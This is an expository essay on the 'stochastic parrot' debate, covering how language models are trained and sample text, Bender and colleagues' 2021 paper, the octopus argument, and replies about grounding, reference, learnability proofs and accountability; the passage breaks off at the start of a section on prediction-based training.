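# The "stochastic parrot" dispute: can a scaled-up text predictor gain new kinds of capability, and does evolution's pace bear on the answer?

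## How a language model works and where the phrase "stochastic parrot" comes from

"Stochastic parrot" is a metaphor for a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) coined it in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* for a system that joins words together by probability, following patterns in its training text, without reference to what the words mean. People now use the phrase as shorthand for the view that these programs understand nothing, however good their sentences look. Others reply that a program has to pick up real abilities to predict text well, and that the phrase leaves those abilities out. Much of the dispute is about how such a program learns and how it produces a sentence.

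### Tokens, prediction and the loss

A language model works on tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. "Bird" is normally one token, while "unthinkable" may be split into "un", "think" and "able". The model's vocabulary is a fixed list of every token it can handle, typically tens of thousands or more. At each step, the model takes a sequence of tokens and outputs only the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next.

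The computation depends on parameters (also called weights), the adjustable numbers inside the model. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion of them. A model's parameters start out random, so its first predictions are useless. Pretraining, the first stage of training, adjusts them using a very large body of text. Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains the right answers. The training program compares the model's probabilities with the token that came next in the text, then shifts the parameters slightly so that this token would have received a higher probability. It repeats this an enormous number of times on more text.

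The quantity that training reduces has the name cross-entropy loss, and Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, gives it as the standard objective of pretraining. In symbols:

L = −(1/N) × Σ log p(token t | earlier tokens)

Here N is the number of tokens in the text, and p(token t | earlier tokens) is the probability the model gave to the token that actually appears at position t. The loss, L, is the average penalty over all positions. The penalty at a position is zero if the model gave the actual token a probability of 1, and large if it gave that token a probability near 0.

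Suppose the model had only three words to choose from, and the training text contained "The bird landed on the branch." After "The bird landed on the", the model gives "roof" a probability of 0.5, "branch" 0.3 and "piano" 0.2. The right word is "branch", so the loss at this position is −ln 0.3, or 1.20. The model computes the three probabilities from three raw scores, and calculus shows how to change each score to reduce the loss. The right word's score goes up in proportion to the probability it lacked (1 − 0.3 = 0.7), and each wrong word's score goes down in proportion to the probability it had. With a step size of 0.5, "branch" gains 0.35, "roof" loses 0.25 and "piano" loses 0.10. The new scores convert to probabilities of 0.43 for "branch", 0.39 for "roof" and 0.18 for "piano", which lowers the loss to 0.85.

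The toy example changes the scores directly. In a real model, each update changes the parameters that produce the scores, in much smaller steps. The model uses the same parameters for every sentence, so training on a sentence about birds and branches also slightly changes its predictions about squirrels and kites. This sharing is why training can teach a model more than a list of sentences.

The loss also has a minimum above zero. If this opening continues with "roof" six times in ten across the training text, "branch" three times and "piano" once, the best possible prediction gives those words probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and its average loss is still about 0.90. So the objective favours a model that matches the spread of likely continuations over one that puts all its probability on the most common word.

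In slides for a 2024 talk, Bender defined a language model as "a model of the distribution of the spellings of (parts of) words" in a collection of text. Hardly anyone would object to that as a description of the training objective. But she adds on the same slide that the likely next sequence of letters and punctuation is the only thing such a model "learns", which is a claim about the result of training. The objective scores the probabilities the model produces but doesn't restrict how the model computes them, so finding out what that computation amounts to requires separate study.

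### How a model picks a word, and where chance comes in

To write text, the program has to choose each token using the model's probabilities. The simplest way is to draw a random number between 0 and 1. With the updated figures from the example, a number below 0.43 gives "branch", one between 0.43 and 0.82 gives "roof", and anything higher gives "piano". If the number is 0.61, the program adds "roof" to the text, feeds the longer text back into the model, and draws again for the next token. It can write a whole essay by repeating these steps.

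Developers can change how the draw works without changing the model. Greedy selection skips the draw and always takes the most probable token. A temperature below 1 sharpens the probabilities, and one above 1 flattens them. Top-p sampling draws from only the most probable tokens, keeping as many as it takes for their probabilities to add up to a chosen total.

| Next word | Before the update | After the update | Updated, temperature 0.5 | Updated, top-p 0.8 |
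|---|---|---|---|---|
| branch | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| roof | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| piano | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0 |

Lin insists on distinguishing the learned distribution from any particular sample. A single bad answer may come from an unlucky draw or a poor setting, and a good one may also be luck.

"Stochastic" comes from a Greek word for guesswork and in probability theory means randomly determined. Pretraining starts from random parameters and takes the text in shuffled order, so two runs on the same data end with different parameters. Once training stops, the parameters stay fixed, and the same input yields the same probabilities (apart from small rounding effects in the hardware). The output can still vary because each token is drawn at random according to those probabilities.

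Bender uses "stochastic" to refer to this random draw. In *Unsafe AI for Education* (Bender, Costello and colleagues, 2025), a conversation held in October 2024 for the *Journal of Interactive Media in Education*, an interviewer suggested to her that a chatbot makes new text, whereas a parrot repeats. She answered that "stochastic" already covers this because it means "randomised, but according to the probability distribution", so the parroting is not verbatim. The output therefore need not match any sentence in the training text. The criticism lies mainly in the word "parrot". Switching a model to greedy selection removes the randomness from its writing, and nobody thinks that this changes whether it understands.

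### Post-training

A freshly pretrained model continues text. Given a question, it may well produce more questions, because lists of questions are common in its training data. Post-training teaches it to answer. In instruction tuning, developers train the model on curated pairs of instructions and good responses, using much the same loss as in pretraining. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge the model's outputs, and training raises the probability of the kind of answer they preferred. The reward can also come from an automatic check, such as whether code runs. In these reward-based methods, the model samples whole answers and is updated based on their scores, with no text to supply a correct next token. Because the answers are sampled, chance affects training here too.

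Post-training changes the same parameters that hold the model's knowledge and skills, so Lin rejects the idea that it only adds a filter to a raw text predictor. A company then builds the model into a product by adding standing instructions, safety filters, search and other tools. The surrounding software can treat some of the model's output as a command, carry it out, and feed the result back to the model as new text.

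How much post-training matters for the label is disputed. Bender (2026), in the encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence*, mentions human feedback mainly as labour that the industry hides, and holds that today's chatbots, though complex, manipulate only linguistic form. But after post-training, a model's probabilities reflect what raters and automatic checks rewarded as well as how words combine in existing text. In that respect at least, the 2021 wording fits a current chatbot less exactly than it fitted GPT-3.

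### The 2021 paper

Two researchers at the University of Washington, the computational linguist Emily M. Bender and Angelina McMillan-Major, wrote the paper with Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who led Google's AI ethics team. Mitchell signed it "Shmargaret Shmitchell" because Google had asked Gebru in late November 2020 to retract the paper or remove the names of Google's employees. According to a timeline in Bender's slides (2022), Google fired Gebru on 2 December 2020 and Mitchell on 19 February 2021, though Google told Gebru it was accepting her resignation. The paper was already in the news when it came out in March 2021 at a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency.

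"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" defines language models broadly, as systems trained to predict a token from the text before it or around it. It lists twelve recent ones, from Google's BERT of 2019, with 340 million parameters and 16 gigabytes of training text, to Google's Switch-C of 2021, with 1.57 trillion parameters and 745 gigabytes. Switch-C has about 4,600 times as many parameters as BERT and was trained on about 47 times as much text. None of the twelve was a chatbot of the present kind. BERT fills gaps in a text using the words on both sides, rather than writing from left to right. The broad definition also includes the older n-gram models, which predict each word from a handful of preceding ones, usually five or fewer. "Stitching together" observed sequences is close to a literal description of what n-gram models do. The newer models on the list use a design called the transformer,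 which takes in much longer stretches of text and has no table of phrases to look up.

In the paper's sixth section, Bender and colleagues described a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, guided by probabilities about how they combine, "but without any reference to meaning: a stochastic parrot." They reasoned that training text contains only the form of language and none of its meaning, as Bender had argued earlier with the linguist Alexander Koller. "Haphazardly" seems too strong even for the models of 2021. Chance affects which word is sampled, but the probabilities come from long training to reduce the model's prediction error.

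Most of the paper is about other things, including the environment. Citing earlier estimates by Emma Strubell and colleagues, the authors compared the 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide emitted in training one translation model with the roughly 5 tonnes an average person emits in a year. The 284 tonnes included an automated search for the best design, so the figure isn't representative of an ordinary training run. A single training run of the basic BERT model was estimated to use about as much energy as a flight across America. The authors also asked who bears the environmental harm, noting that people in the Maldives and Sudan face floods while nobody was building comparable models for Dhivehi or Sudanese Arabic.

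"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" also argues that a very large collection of text need not be varied. OpenAI gathered the training text for GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, by following links from the discussion site Reddit. A 2016 survey found that 67% of Reddit's American users were men and 64% were between 18 and 29. The makers of the corpus behind Switch-C discarded every page containing any of about 400 "bad" words, most of them to do with sex, and this also removed writing by and for gay and transgender people. Models pick up the slant of their training text. One study found that BERT linked phrases about people with disabilities to more negative words. The paper uses the term "documentation debt" for the position of developers whose data are undocumented and too large to document afterwards. It proposes that developers collect only as much data as they can afford to document.

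The parrot comparison concerns another risk, that readers will place too much trust in fluent text. People interpret language by working out what its author must have meant, even when it has no author. Given a few questions and answers about a Russian mercenary group, GPT-3 continued with a paragraph-long biography of the group's leader, including his birth year, seat in parliament and list of campaigns. A reader naturally assumes that such a text has an author who meant what it says. Misplaced trust in machine translation has caused real harm. Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook's software translated his "good morning" into Hebrew as "attack them".

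Bender traces the habit to 1966, when Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a program that used simple rules to answer people. If someone typed "You hate me", it would reply "What makes you think I hate you?" Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private.

Of these arguments, only the one about trust depends on the claim that there is no meaning behind a model's words, and only partly, because a model that understands what it writes can still be wrong and mislead readers. A model that understood every word it wrote would still use electricity, and it could still have learned its views from Reddit posts by young men.

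### How Bender and Mitchell limit the phrase

The phrase soon spread beyond the paper. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, applied it to himself and everyone else in a December 2022 tweet. The American Dialect Society made it the AI-related word of the year for 2023. Bender and colleagues said in the 2025 interview that the paper had more than 8,000 citations.

In that interview, Bender said that she and her co-authors had felt the passage about parrots was risky. In late 2020, few people used language models to generate text. A typical model was part of a larger system, such as transcription software, where it ranked guesses at what a speaker had said, and the information came from the speaker. The passage was about what would happen if people used the models to generate text and readers took the output for the words of someone accountable. ChatGPT appeared about two years later, so the warning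 deserves some credit as a forecast.

She accordingly applies the phrase to language models "in the mode where they are text synthesis machines". This restriction was already in the 2021 paper, where a passage on speech recognition refers to the harms of "LMs used as stochastic parrots" and to keeping the models for other purposes. The 2021 sentence, which comes earlier in the paper, has no such limit, and a reader could fairly take it to cover every language model.

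Gwendolyn Rak interviewed Bender about the phrase for the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, in a piece listed on Bender's *Media* page under 30 June 2026. According to the summary in AInauten's *Emily Bender Sets the Record Straight on “Stochastic Parrots”*, Bender said that the phrase had only ever referred to large language models that generate synthetic text, not to all artificial intelligence, and that she did not mean it as an insult. In the 2025 interview, she explained that saying a language model has no inner life simply describes it, and that the phrase becomes insulting when someone applies it to people.

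According to *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Mitchell applies the label differently, excluding "AI systems" from it in a 2026 essay. The label would then cover a bare language model but not a product built around one. Bender seems less inclined to make that exception. In the 2024 conversation, she used the phrase for a product, calling the AI-written overview at the top of a Google search "a stochastic parrot thing". Anyone trying to refute the phrase therefore has to say which version they mean. Writing in October, Salvaggio (2026) called the analogy "increasingly contested" in *🎯🦜*, and some of the disagreement comes from these different uses of the phrase.

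### The verb and the bird

Bender's one regret about the wording is that the noun "parrot", along with the picture of one in the paper's title, makes people think of the animal. She told her interviewers that the phrase is better understood through the verb "to parrot", which means to repeat something back without understanding it, as a schoolchild might with a poem. The verb implies nothing about actual parrots, which she believes "undoubtedly have inner lives of some kind".

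Robert Farrow, one of the interviewers, saw the opposite danger, that calling the machine a parrot may lead people to credit it with a parrot's agency and awareness of its surroundings. Bender thinks it has neither. The comparison can therefore mislead in both directions, and real parrots can do more than the verb "to parrot" suggests.

Someone may argue that because parrots have had millions of years of evolution and never became human-level thinkers, language models will not either. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" (2021) makes no claim about what parrots can or cannot become, so it does not support this argument, which needs its own evidence about evolution. Refuting the argument would not refute the paper's claim about meaning.

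Two questions remain in dispute. The first is whether "parroting" adequately describes what current systems do when they produce text in the way described above, or whether training has given them something that deserves to be called understanding. The second is what the same basic method would yield with more parameters, more text and more computation. The paper's subtitle, *Can Language Models Be Too Big?*, refers to costs and harms rather than to this second question, and the paper did not measure any limit on ability. Its argument against understanding, if sound, would apply to a model of any size. If the argument is unsound, what was true of GPT-3 settles little about its successors.

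## What the phrase claims, and the argument that text alone cannot teach meaning

### One label, eight claims

Calling a language model a stochastic parrot can mean that it only copies its training text. It can also mean that nobody is accountable for what it writes, which would be just as true of a model that never copied anything. In a 2026 LessWrong post, David Manheim sorted the uses of the phrase into seven claims. He thinks the argument has lasted partly because a critic who loses on one claim can switch to another without saying so. A commenter replied that he had left out grounding, the connection between words and what they are about. The table includes it as an eighth claim.

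| Claim | What it says about language models | What would count against it | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markovian | They are Markov chains, which pick each token by how often it followed the preceding ones in the training text | Internal states that do more than store such frequencies | Present behaviour |
| Unreasoning | They lack the inner operations that make up reasoning, even when their answers are right | Evidence of those operations inside a model | Present behaviour |
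| Optimization artifact | Training gives them a surface pattern that looks like competence and breaks on unfamiliar problems | Reliable success on problems unlike the training data | Present behaviour and future limits |
| Frozen knowledge | Their parameters stay fixed after training, so they cannot revise a belief | Proper use of new information that contradicts the old | Present behaviour |
| Social-normative | Reasoning means giving reasons and answering for them, which they cannot do | A community that holds a model to its commitments | Social standing |
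| Teleological | Reasoning serves goals, and they have none of their own | Goals that persist across situations though nobody trained them in | Present behaviour and future limits |
| Spiritual | Thought needs consciousness, a soul or something else beyond computation | Nothing a model could do | Future limits |
| Grounding | Their words have no connection to anything outside language | A model that learns such a connection from text | Future limits of training on text |

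Manheim considers the Markovian claim obsolete because it fitted n-gram models but does not fit transformers. The frozen-knowledge claim is right that the parameters stay fixed, but the model can still use a fact or a rule given in the prompt, as GPT-3 could before the parrot paper came out. The model loses the new fact when the conversation ends, unless the surrounding software stores it. Whether using a fact this way counts as revising a belief depends on how one defines "belief".

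The unreasoning claim can turn into the spiritual one. If a critic names a particular operation that reasoning requires, researchers can check for it by studying a model's insides. But if the critic says that no such finding would ever count, the claim is no longer empirical. The same commenter similarly distinguished critics who predict what these systems will fail to do from critics who define language use so that no machine can qualify. It helps to find out which kind of critic one is talking to before offering evidence.

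Manheim reads the 2021 paper as a mixture of the unreasoning, optimization-artifact and social-normative claims. The commenter seems right that this reading leaves out grounding. Bender and colleagues wrote that a model's text is not grounded in "any model of the world", and they took their view of meaning from a paper that is largely about grounding.

### The octopus argument

That paper is Bender and Koller (2020), *Climbing towards NLU*, where NLU stands for natural language understanding. By "form" they mean anything observable about language, such as marks on a page or the movements of a speaker's mouth. They define meaning as a relation:

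M ⊆ E × I

E is the set of expressions in a language, and I is the set of communicative intents, the things people use expressions to get across. M contains the pairs (e, i) in which expression e can evoke intent i. For example, one pair consists of "Open the window!" and a speaker's wish that the listener open a window. Understanding an expression means working out i from e. Listeners do this using a second relation, between expressions and their conventional meanings, which stay the same from one use to the next.

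The argument then runs as follows:

1. Meaning relates linguistic form to something outside language.
2. A language model's training supplies only form.
3. Form alone does not carry enough information to recover the relation.
4. So a system trained only on form cannot learn meaning.

Short versions of the argument often skip the claim that form carries too little information, but the conclusion doesn't follow without it. People learn a great deal about things they have never encountered from the traces those things leave. The dispute is over whether text holds enough traces of what people mean.

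Bender and Koller support their answer with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. It knows no English, but it is good at statistics and learns to predict how B will reply to A. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering in B's place.

Small talk goes well, since it mostly requires coherent replies. Then A invents a coconut catapult and sends instructions for building one. The octopus has never connected "rope" or "coconut" with any object and couldn't pick out a coconut if it saw one, so it repeats something B often said, "Cool idea, great job!" A may accept this, but only because she assumes that a person meant it. Finally, a bear chases A, who has some sticks and asks how to make a weapon. Bender and Koller say the octopus can't give her any useful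 advice.

In *ChatGPT in a Medical Setting*, Bender (2023) puts the audience in the octopus's place. She asks whether they could learn Thai in the National Library of Thailand, with unlimited time and good food, if someone had removed every book that contains pictures or any language but Thai. People suggest looking for an illustrated encyclopedia or a Thai translation of a book they know well. Bender answers that only strategies that bring in outside information work.

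These stories rely on our intuitions about what a clever listener could learn, which are a poor guide to what months of computation could extract from billions of sentences. Bender and Koller deny that the amount of text matters, because their octopus may listen for as long as it likes. But listening to two people's small talk, even without limit, differs from reading a large share of what people have written, which includes botany, instructions for making rope and advice on bears.

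They also cite research on children. Dutch children who watched German television didn't pick up German, and infants learning English could learn to distinguish Mandarin sounds by listening to a live speaker but not by watching television. This is good evidence that young children need interaction. It's weaker evidence about what a system could learn from the form of text alone, because the children failed even though television gave them pictures as well as speech.

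### The argument's own test cases

Bender and Koller tried the bear emergency on the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. In one continuation, the advice was to hit the bear with a stick and run to the store. In another, it was to place the sticks over one's head, after which "your heart will stop and you will not feel fear." A current chatbot will usually give sensible advice, but its training text is full of such advice, so this doesn't show that it has connected "bear" with bears. GPT-2's nonsense was also never good evidence for a limit on all text-trained systems, since it showed only what GPT-2 could do.

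The arithmetic example is more awkward for Bender and Koller. They gave GPT-2 the words "Three plus five equals" and collected five continuations. Four gave a wrong number (seven, six, ten and five), and one turned into a conversation between cartoon characters. Bender and Koller concluded that such a sum was beyond the "current capability" of GPT-2 and, they would argue, of "any pure LM". Critics now quote this as a prediction that no language model would ever add three and five. The wording is less definite than that, because "current" may apply to "any pure LM" as well as to GPT-2. But the rest of the paper supports the critics' reading, because it is about what such systems can learn in principle, and it defines a language model as any system trained only to predict strings.

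GPT-3 fitted that definition. OpenAI reported in 2020 that the model got every two-digit addition in its test right when the prompt included solved examples. Today's chatbots do far harder mathematics, but most have had post-training and some use calculators, so they are not "pure" in that sense.

Bender and Koller used arithmetic as an example of an external world that language has to be interpreted into. If arithmetic is such a world, then a system trained on form has learned to give correct answers about it. If arithmetic is only correct symbol shuffling, then it never tested meaning. Either way, the example doesn't support their argument. It doesn't refute their conclusion either, because a model may add perfectly and still be unable to tell that there are three coconuts on a beach.

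Bender and Koller consider whether more text might let the octopus keep up the deception. They answer that people constantly think of new things to say, so the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and replies. This argument overlooks general rules. A child who can carry a digit can add any two two-digit numbers without memorising any of the 8,100 combinations.

Bender and Koller also imagine training a model on all the Java code on the website GitHub, without ever showing it a program run, and then asking it what a program will output. They call this test ridiculous and say that this is their point, because the training data never contained the information needed to pass it. But they concede that real code contains unit tests, short checks stating what a piece of code should return for a given input. They reply that a learner could use these only if its developer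 had equipped it to recognise them. It's hard to see why, since the expected result in a unit test is text like any other, and a model that can work it out will predict it better.

So the training data may hold more than the words "only form" suggest. Lakel (2025), in *From LLM to LDM*, makes this objection on a larger scale. He argues that the corpus contains regular traces of how its authors perceived and reasoned, because it was written by millions of people with bodies, experience and places in society. He also complains that the parrot thesis leaves out everything between mimicry and full comprehension. That is a fair criticism of the slogan, but less fair to Bender and Koller, who allow that BERT has "probably learned something about meaning" and call what it learned an incomplete reflection of actual meaning.

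The picture example holds up better. Someone shows a system a photograph and asks how many dogs are jumping. The system was trained on English text and, separately, on unlabelled photographs, so nothing in its training has connected the word "dog" to any part of an image. A person blind from birth couldn't answer from the photograph either, yet nobody would say she doesn't understand the question. So failing the test shows that a system lacks one particular link between words and the world, but we need a theory of meaning to say how much that matters.

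Translation shows how hard the argument is to test. In 2018 researchers built systems that translated between two languages after training on separate texts in each, with no paired sentences. Bender and Koller admit that if such systems matched those trained on human translations, this would seem to contradict their conclusion. But they also offer another reading, that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. That may be true, but if they can say the same of every task a text-trained system does well, no performance by such a system could count against their argument.

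### Meaning as the role a concept plays

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, reject the idea that a word gets its meaning from the object it picks out. "Justice" picks out no object, and people can think about a perpetual motion machine or an aphid-sized accordion although neither exists. Even "postage stamp" is less tied to objects than it seems, since a stamp could be made of glass, be too small to see, or exist only as a record on a computer. They argue that something is a stamp roughly because you pay for it and attach it to a letter to have the letter delivered. When credit cards changed what can count as payment, the concept of a stamp changed too, without anyone having to look at a stamp.

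In philosophy, conceptual role theory holds that a concept's meaning lies largely in how it relates to other concepts. The case for language models also requires that text reveal these relations. Piantadosi and Hill argue that it does because people's concepts produced the text. They compare this to inferring a theory of gravity from measurements of the moon's movement, which is possible because gravity causes the movement.

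They cite some evidence that it works in practice. Abdou and colleagues found that a model trained only on text had recovered much of the geometry of colour, meaning which colours are close to which others. Patel and Pavlick found that a few examples were enough to line up a model's relations with the real ones. If that holds widely, a text-trained model is something like an accurate map without a "you are here" mark, and the octopus is missing less than the story implies.

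Piantadosi and Hill are a little unfair to Bender and Koller when they say that the octopus test assumes that reference determines meaning. Bender and Koller define meaning in terms of communicative intents, and explicitly allow these to concern bank accounts or a purely hypothetical world, so words without objects are not a counterexample to their definition. But the coconut example does rely on reference, and Piantadosi and Hill's reply to it is stronger. They grant that the octopus doesn't know what a coconut looks like, but compare it to people who talked meaningfully about water before anyone knew that it was H₂O.

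*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) responds to the use of conceptual role theory in defence of language models. On that theory, a word's meaning depends on the part its concept plays in an individual's reasoning or in guiding her actions, so anyone who applies it to a model has to show that the model reasons. The paper adds that the theory fits logical words most naturally. "And" means what it does because you can infer "it is raining and it is cold" from "it is raining" and "it is cold", and the reverse. No such rules connect "coconut" to the fruit. Piantadosi and Hill accept part of the burden of proof. They say that neither the training data nor the training objective can settle what a model means, and that researchers have to examine how its internal states relate to each other. This seems to be their most useful point, because it also applies to anyone who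 infers from a model's training on text that its output lacks meaning.

Borchmann (2025) makes a similar defence in *Language Models Model Language*, drawing on the Polish linguist Witold Mańczak. Most words can be defined using other words, but a few have to be taken as self-evident, like axioms in mathematics, to avoid circular definitions. This concedes something to Bender and Koller, since people presumably learn those few words from experience, and a model has to get them from somewhere too. Borchmann answers that nobody asks whether a calculator knows what "1+2" truly means before using it. That justifies using a calculator, but it doesn't show that the calculator understands sums.

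### Reference borrowed from a community

Relations between words cannot by themselves fix what the words refer to. The philosopher Hilary Putnam illustrated this with Twin Earth, an imaginary planet just like ours except that the liquid in its rivers has a different chemical make-up, XYZ. Before modern chemistry, people on both planets would have said exactly the same things about "water". Yet the word referred to H₂O here and to XYZ there, because those were the liquids each population had been talking about.

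Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, turn this into a defence of language models. If ants crawling through sand happen to trace the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", they haven't said anything. But if Luke, a student, reads the same sentence in a short, mistaken article and sends it to you, he has said something false about Peano, since Gödel proved the theorem. Luke knows nothing else about Peano and couldn't tell him from Gödel. The name still refers to Peano when Luke uses it, because he picked it up from a community whose use of it goes back to Peano himself.

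A model that trains on the same article and writes the same sentence looks more like Luke than like the ants. Its input is words with a history, and that history exists whether or not the model has access to it. It is still undecided whether a model belongs to the linguistic community in the relevant way. Mandelkern and Linzen think the usual reasons for denying this are weak, but they don't claim to have a decisive argument that it does belong.

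One of those reasons concerns intention. Luke borrows the name because he means to use it as others do. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* argues from two premises, that words have literal meaning only if certain intentions lie behind them and that language models cannot plausibly have such intentions. It answers Mandelkern and Linzen by arguing that deferring to a community also takes an intention. Mandelkern and Linzen have a good reply to the demand for richer intentions. Luke intends to talk about whoever proved the theorem but ends up talking about Peano, so a speaker's beliefs about a name don't decide what it refers to. An intention merely to use a name as others do is a smaller demand, and it's less clear whether a model meets it or whether reference needs it.

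Even if this argument succeeded completely, much of the octopus argument would still hold. Mandelkern and Linzen point out that Bender and Koller ask whether training can teach a model how words relate to things, while their own paper asks only whether the model's words refer to things. The octopus's "coconut" might refer to coconuts because it got the word from A and B, but the octopus still couldn't find one. Borrowed reference would, however, undermine the idea that a model's sentences are meaningless until a reader interprets them.

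### Training on success, pictures and tools

One reply is that post-training adds something text lacks, a signal about whether an output succeeded. Coelho Mollo and Millière develop this idea in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023). The problem is how a model's internal states, which are lists of numbers (vectors), could be about anything in the world. They distinguish five kinds of grounding and treat referential grounding, a connection to the things themselves, as the most important. They hold that a state can acquire this connection through its causal history.

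The metal strip in a thermostat bends with the temperature, and engineers put it there for that reason, so it is reasonable to say that the bend represents temperature. Similarly, when human raters reward a model's answers for being true, training keeps the internal states that help the model describe the world correctly, and it keeps them because they track the world. According to *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023), Coelho Mollo and Millière also allow that some models develop such states in limited domains without human feedback.

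How far the argument applies depends on what raters reward. A rater who looks up the population of Peru passes on information about Peru, while one who prefers the confident-sounding answer teaches the model what sounds confident. Automatic checks can also pass on information about the world. Running a program tests it against what a computer does, which addresses the Java example fairly directly. But Coelho Mollo and Millière take no position on whether a grounded model understands anything, and *Meaning and understanding in large language models* reasonably asks what referential grounding is worth if it isn't evidence of understanding.

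Bender and Koller agree that a system could conceivably learn meaning if form comes with some kind of grounding data, such as photographs, records of successful conversations or even eye movements, to the extent that the data reflect what people intend. So their argument, taken strictly, doesn't apply to a system that has learned from captioned pictures. People who cite it against today's chatbots also need to argue that the pictures and human feedback make too little difference, and the 2020 paper offers no argument for that.

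The argument is harder to apply to models that use tools. A model connected to a railway's live data can report whether a train has left. Salvaggio, a writer and artist who defends the parrot metaphor, answers that this makes the model more useful but changes little about meaning, because the state of the train still reaches it as text. Yet a passenger reading a departure board also gets the news as text, so any difference must lie in what the passenger already knows about trains. A live connection does supply text that changes when the train leaves, and the octopus had no such source after it cut the cable.

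Researchers have not converged on any of these replies. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2022 survey in which about half of the researchers in language processing agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense. The survey predates ChatGPT, so opinion may have changed since.

### What mathematicians can prove about learning from form

Some computer scientists have turned the dispute into a mathematical question. Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, looked at what a learner could get from assertions, pieces of text that give indirect clues to meaning. A unit test is an example, since it states that two expressions have the same value. They didn't ask whether a learner could find out what the expressions refer to. They asked for something weaker, which they call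 emulation: the learner must give each expression a representation that preserves relations of meaning, such as which expressions are equivalent. In symbols, with f(e) for the learner's representation of e:

f(e) = f(e′) exactly when e and e′ have the same meaning

The positive result covers strongly transparent languages, such as simple arithmetic, in which an expression has the same value wherever it occurs. A learner that can consult assertions about any pair of expressions could go through all expressions in a fixed order and represent each one by the first expression equal to it. "2 + 3", "4 + 1" and "5" would then share a representation, and the learner would have sorted every expression correctly without knowing what five is.

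In many languages, an expression's value can vary with its context. In a computer program, for example, the value of "x + 1" depends on what x was set to earlier. Merrill and colleagues proved that for classes of such languages, emulation can become uncomputable, which means that no algorithm will do it correctly in every case, however much time it has. They concluded that assertions in code or natural language don't provide enough signal to emulate meaning fully.

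This result is the nearest thing to a proof of the octopus argument, but it depends on its assumptions. The learner gets its clues from assertions in the defined sense, whereas real text contains other kinds of evidence. The learner must also achieve perfect emulation over a whole class of languages, so the result doesn't limit how close an approximation can come in ordinary cases. People presumably don't meet that standard either. The positive result gives only limited support to defenders of language models, because emulation doesn't include any link to the world.

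*Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning* (2022) reports an experiment on the same idea. The researchers invented a strongly transparent language of logical formulas and trained GPT-2 and RoBERTa-style models on the formulas alone. The models learned to evaluate and compare the formulas' values consistently. When the researchers removed transparency but changed nothing else, performance fell substantially. Form alone was therefore enough to teach a simple kind of meaning, which counts against the blanket version of the octopus argument. But dependence on context made the learning much harder, as the proofs would suggest, and English is full of such dependence: Lois Lane can believe that Superman flies without believing that Clark Kent does, although they are the same man. The experiment tested small models on an artificial language, so it doesn't show how much of the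 gap larger models and richer text would close.

### Who answers for the words

The claim about accountability is separate. In her 2023 talk, Bender said that synthetic text can enter a conversation without anyone being accountable for it, and she listed clear accountability by a person or organisation among the conditions for safe use.

That condition does not depend on how capable the model is. A railway company is responsible for the times in its printed timetable, even though the timetable has no understanding. Someone who writes an anonymous letter may understand every word without taking responsibility for any of it. If a hospital uses a model to draft discharge notes, a better model will make fewer mistakes, but the hospital still has to decide who checks the notes and who is liable when a dose is wrong. Institutions and courts settle such questions, and they could do so whether the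 model is poor or excellent.

Some people go further and say that only a being who can answer for its words can reason at all. Manheim lists this as the social-normative claim and calls it "caged" rather than "killed". No test result can refute this definition, but it describes a status that society grants or withholds, and it leaves open how well a model would do on any given problem. People can worry about liability in practice without accepting the definition.

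Salvaggio (2026) defends the metaphor on this ground in *Stochastic Flocks and the Critical Problem of 'Useful' AI*. He grants that language models have improved and that the newer "agents", which write code and carry out tasks in many steps, often do what people want, but he still writes, "The frame holds". He describes an agentic system as a "stochastic flock", many parrots whose outputs feed into one another, so that errors accumulate unseen and become harder to trace to anyone. In one of his examples, a small town uses generated code to schedule its rubbish collection and finds out too late that the requests have been going into a file that the program deletes every night.

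He sensibly argues that critics shouldn't rely on the technology being useless. A system that doesn't work threatens nobody's job, and if this one were useless, critics would only have to wait for the industry to fail. He is less convincing when he says that nobody can reliably document the thought process behind code "created without thinking", because the two sides disagree partly about whether any thinking takes place. The code needs to be reviewed whether or not it does.

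Salvaggio has since stepped back from using the parrot metaphor for agentic systems, partly because, as he explains in *On Flocks*, many people stop listening once they hear it. Bender told him that the hostility to the phrase is not unrelated to misogyny, and he agreed. He also has what he calls a small quibble with the words "without any reference to meaning", because in media studies and some other fields a model's text does have meaning.

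By October he had arrived at his own version: "systems that produce fluent text with no informed intention and operate without accountability". In the 2021 passage, he found it hardest to accept the claim that a language model's text isn't based on any model of the reader's state of mind, since companies use human feedback to fit the text to an imagined reader. He still holds that a language model reproduces the outward form of communication without taking part in it. His version is easier to defend than the original because he claims much less. The part about accountability concerns the people and companies that deploy a model, and they could fix it without changing the model. The part about intention still needs an argument, and the arguments over deference and human feedback haven't settled it.

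## Whether training on prediction limits what a system learns

Many people who call language models parrots base the claim on how the models are trained rather than on a theory of meaning. They argue that because training rewarded the model for predicting text, predicting text is all it does. Floridi, Morley and colleagues defend a careful version of this argument in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (2025). In an example they borrow from the computer scientist Murray Shanahan, a model completes "The first person to walk on the Moon was" with "Neil Armstrong". On their account, the model relies entirely on correlations in its training text. It produces the name because that is the most common continuation, without consulting any knowledge of the Moon landing.

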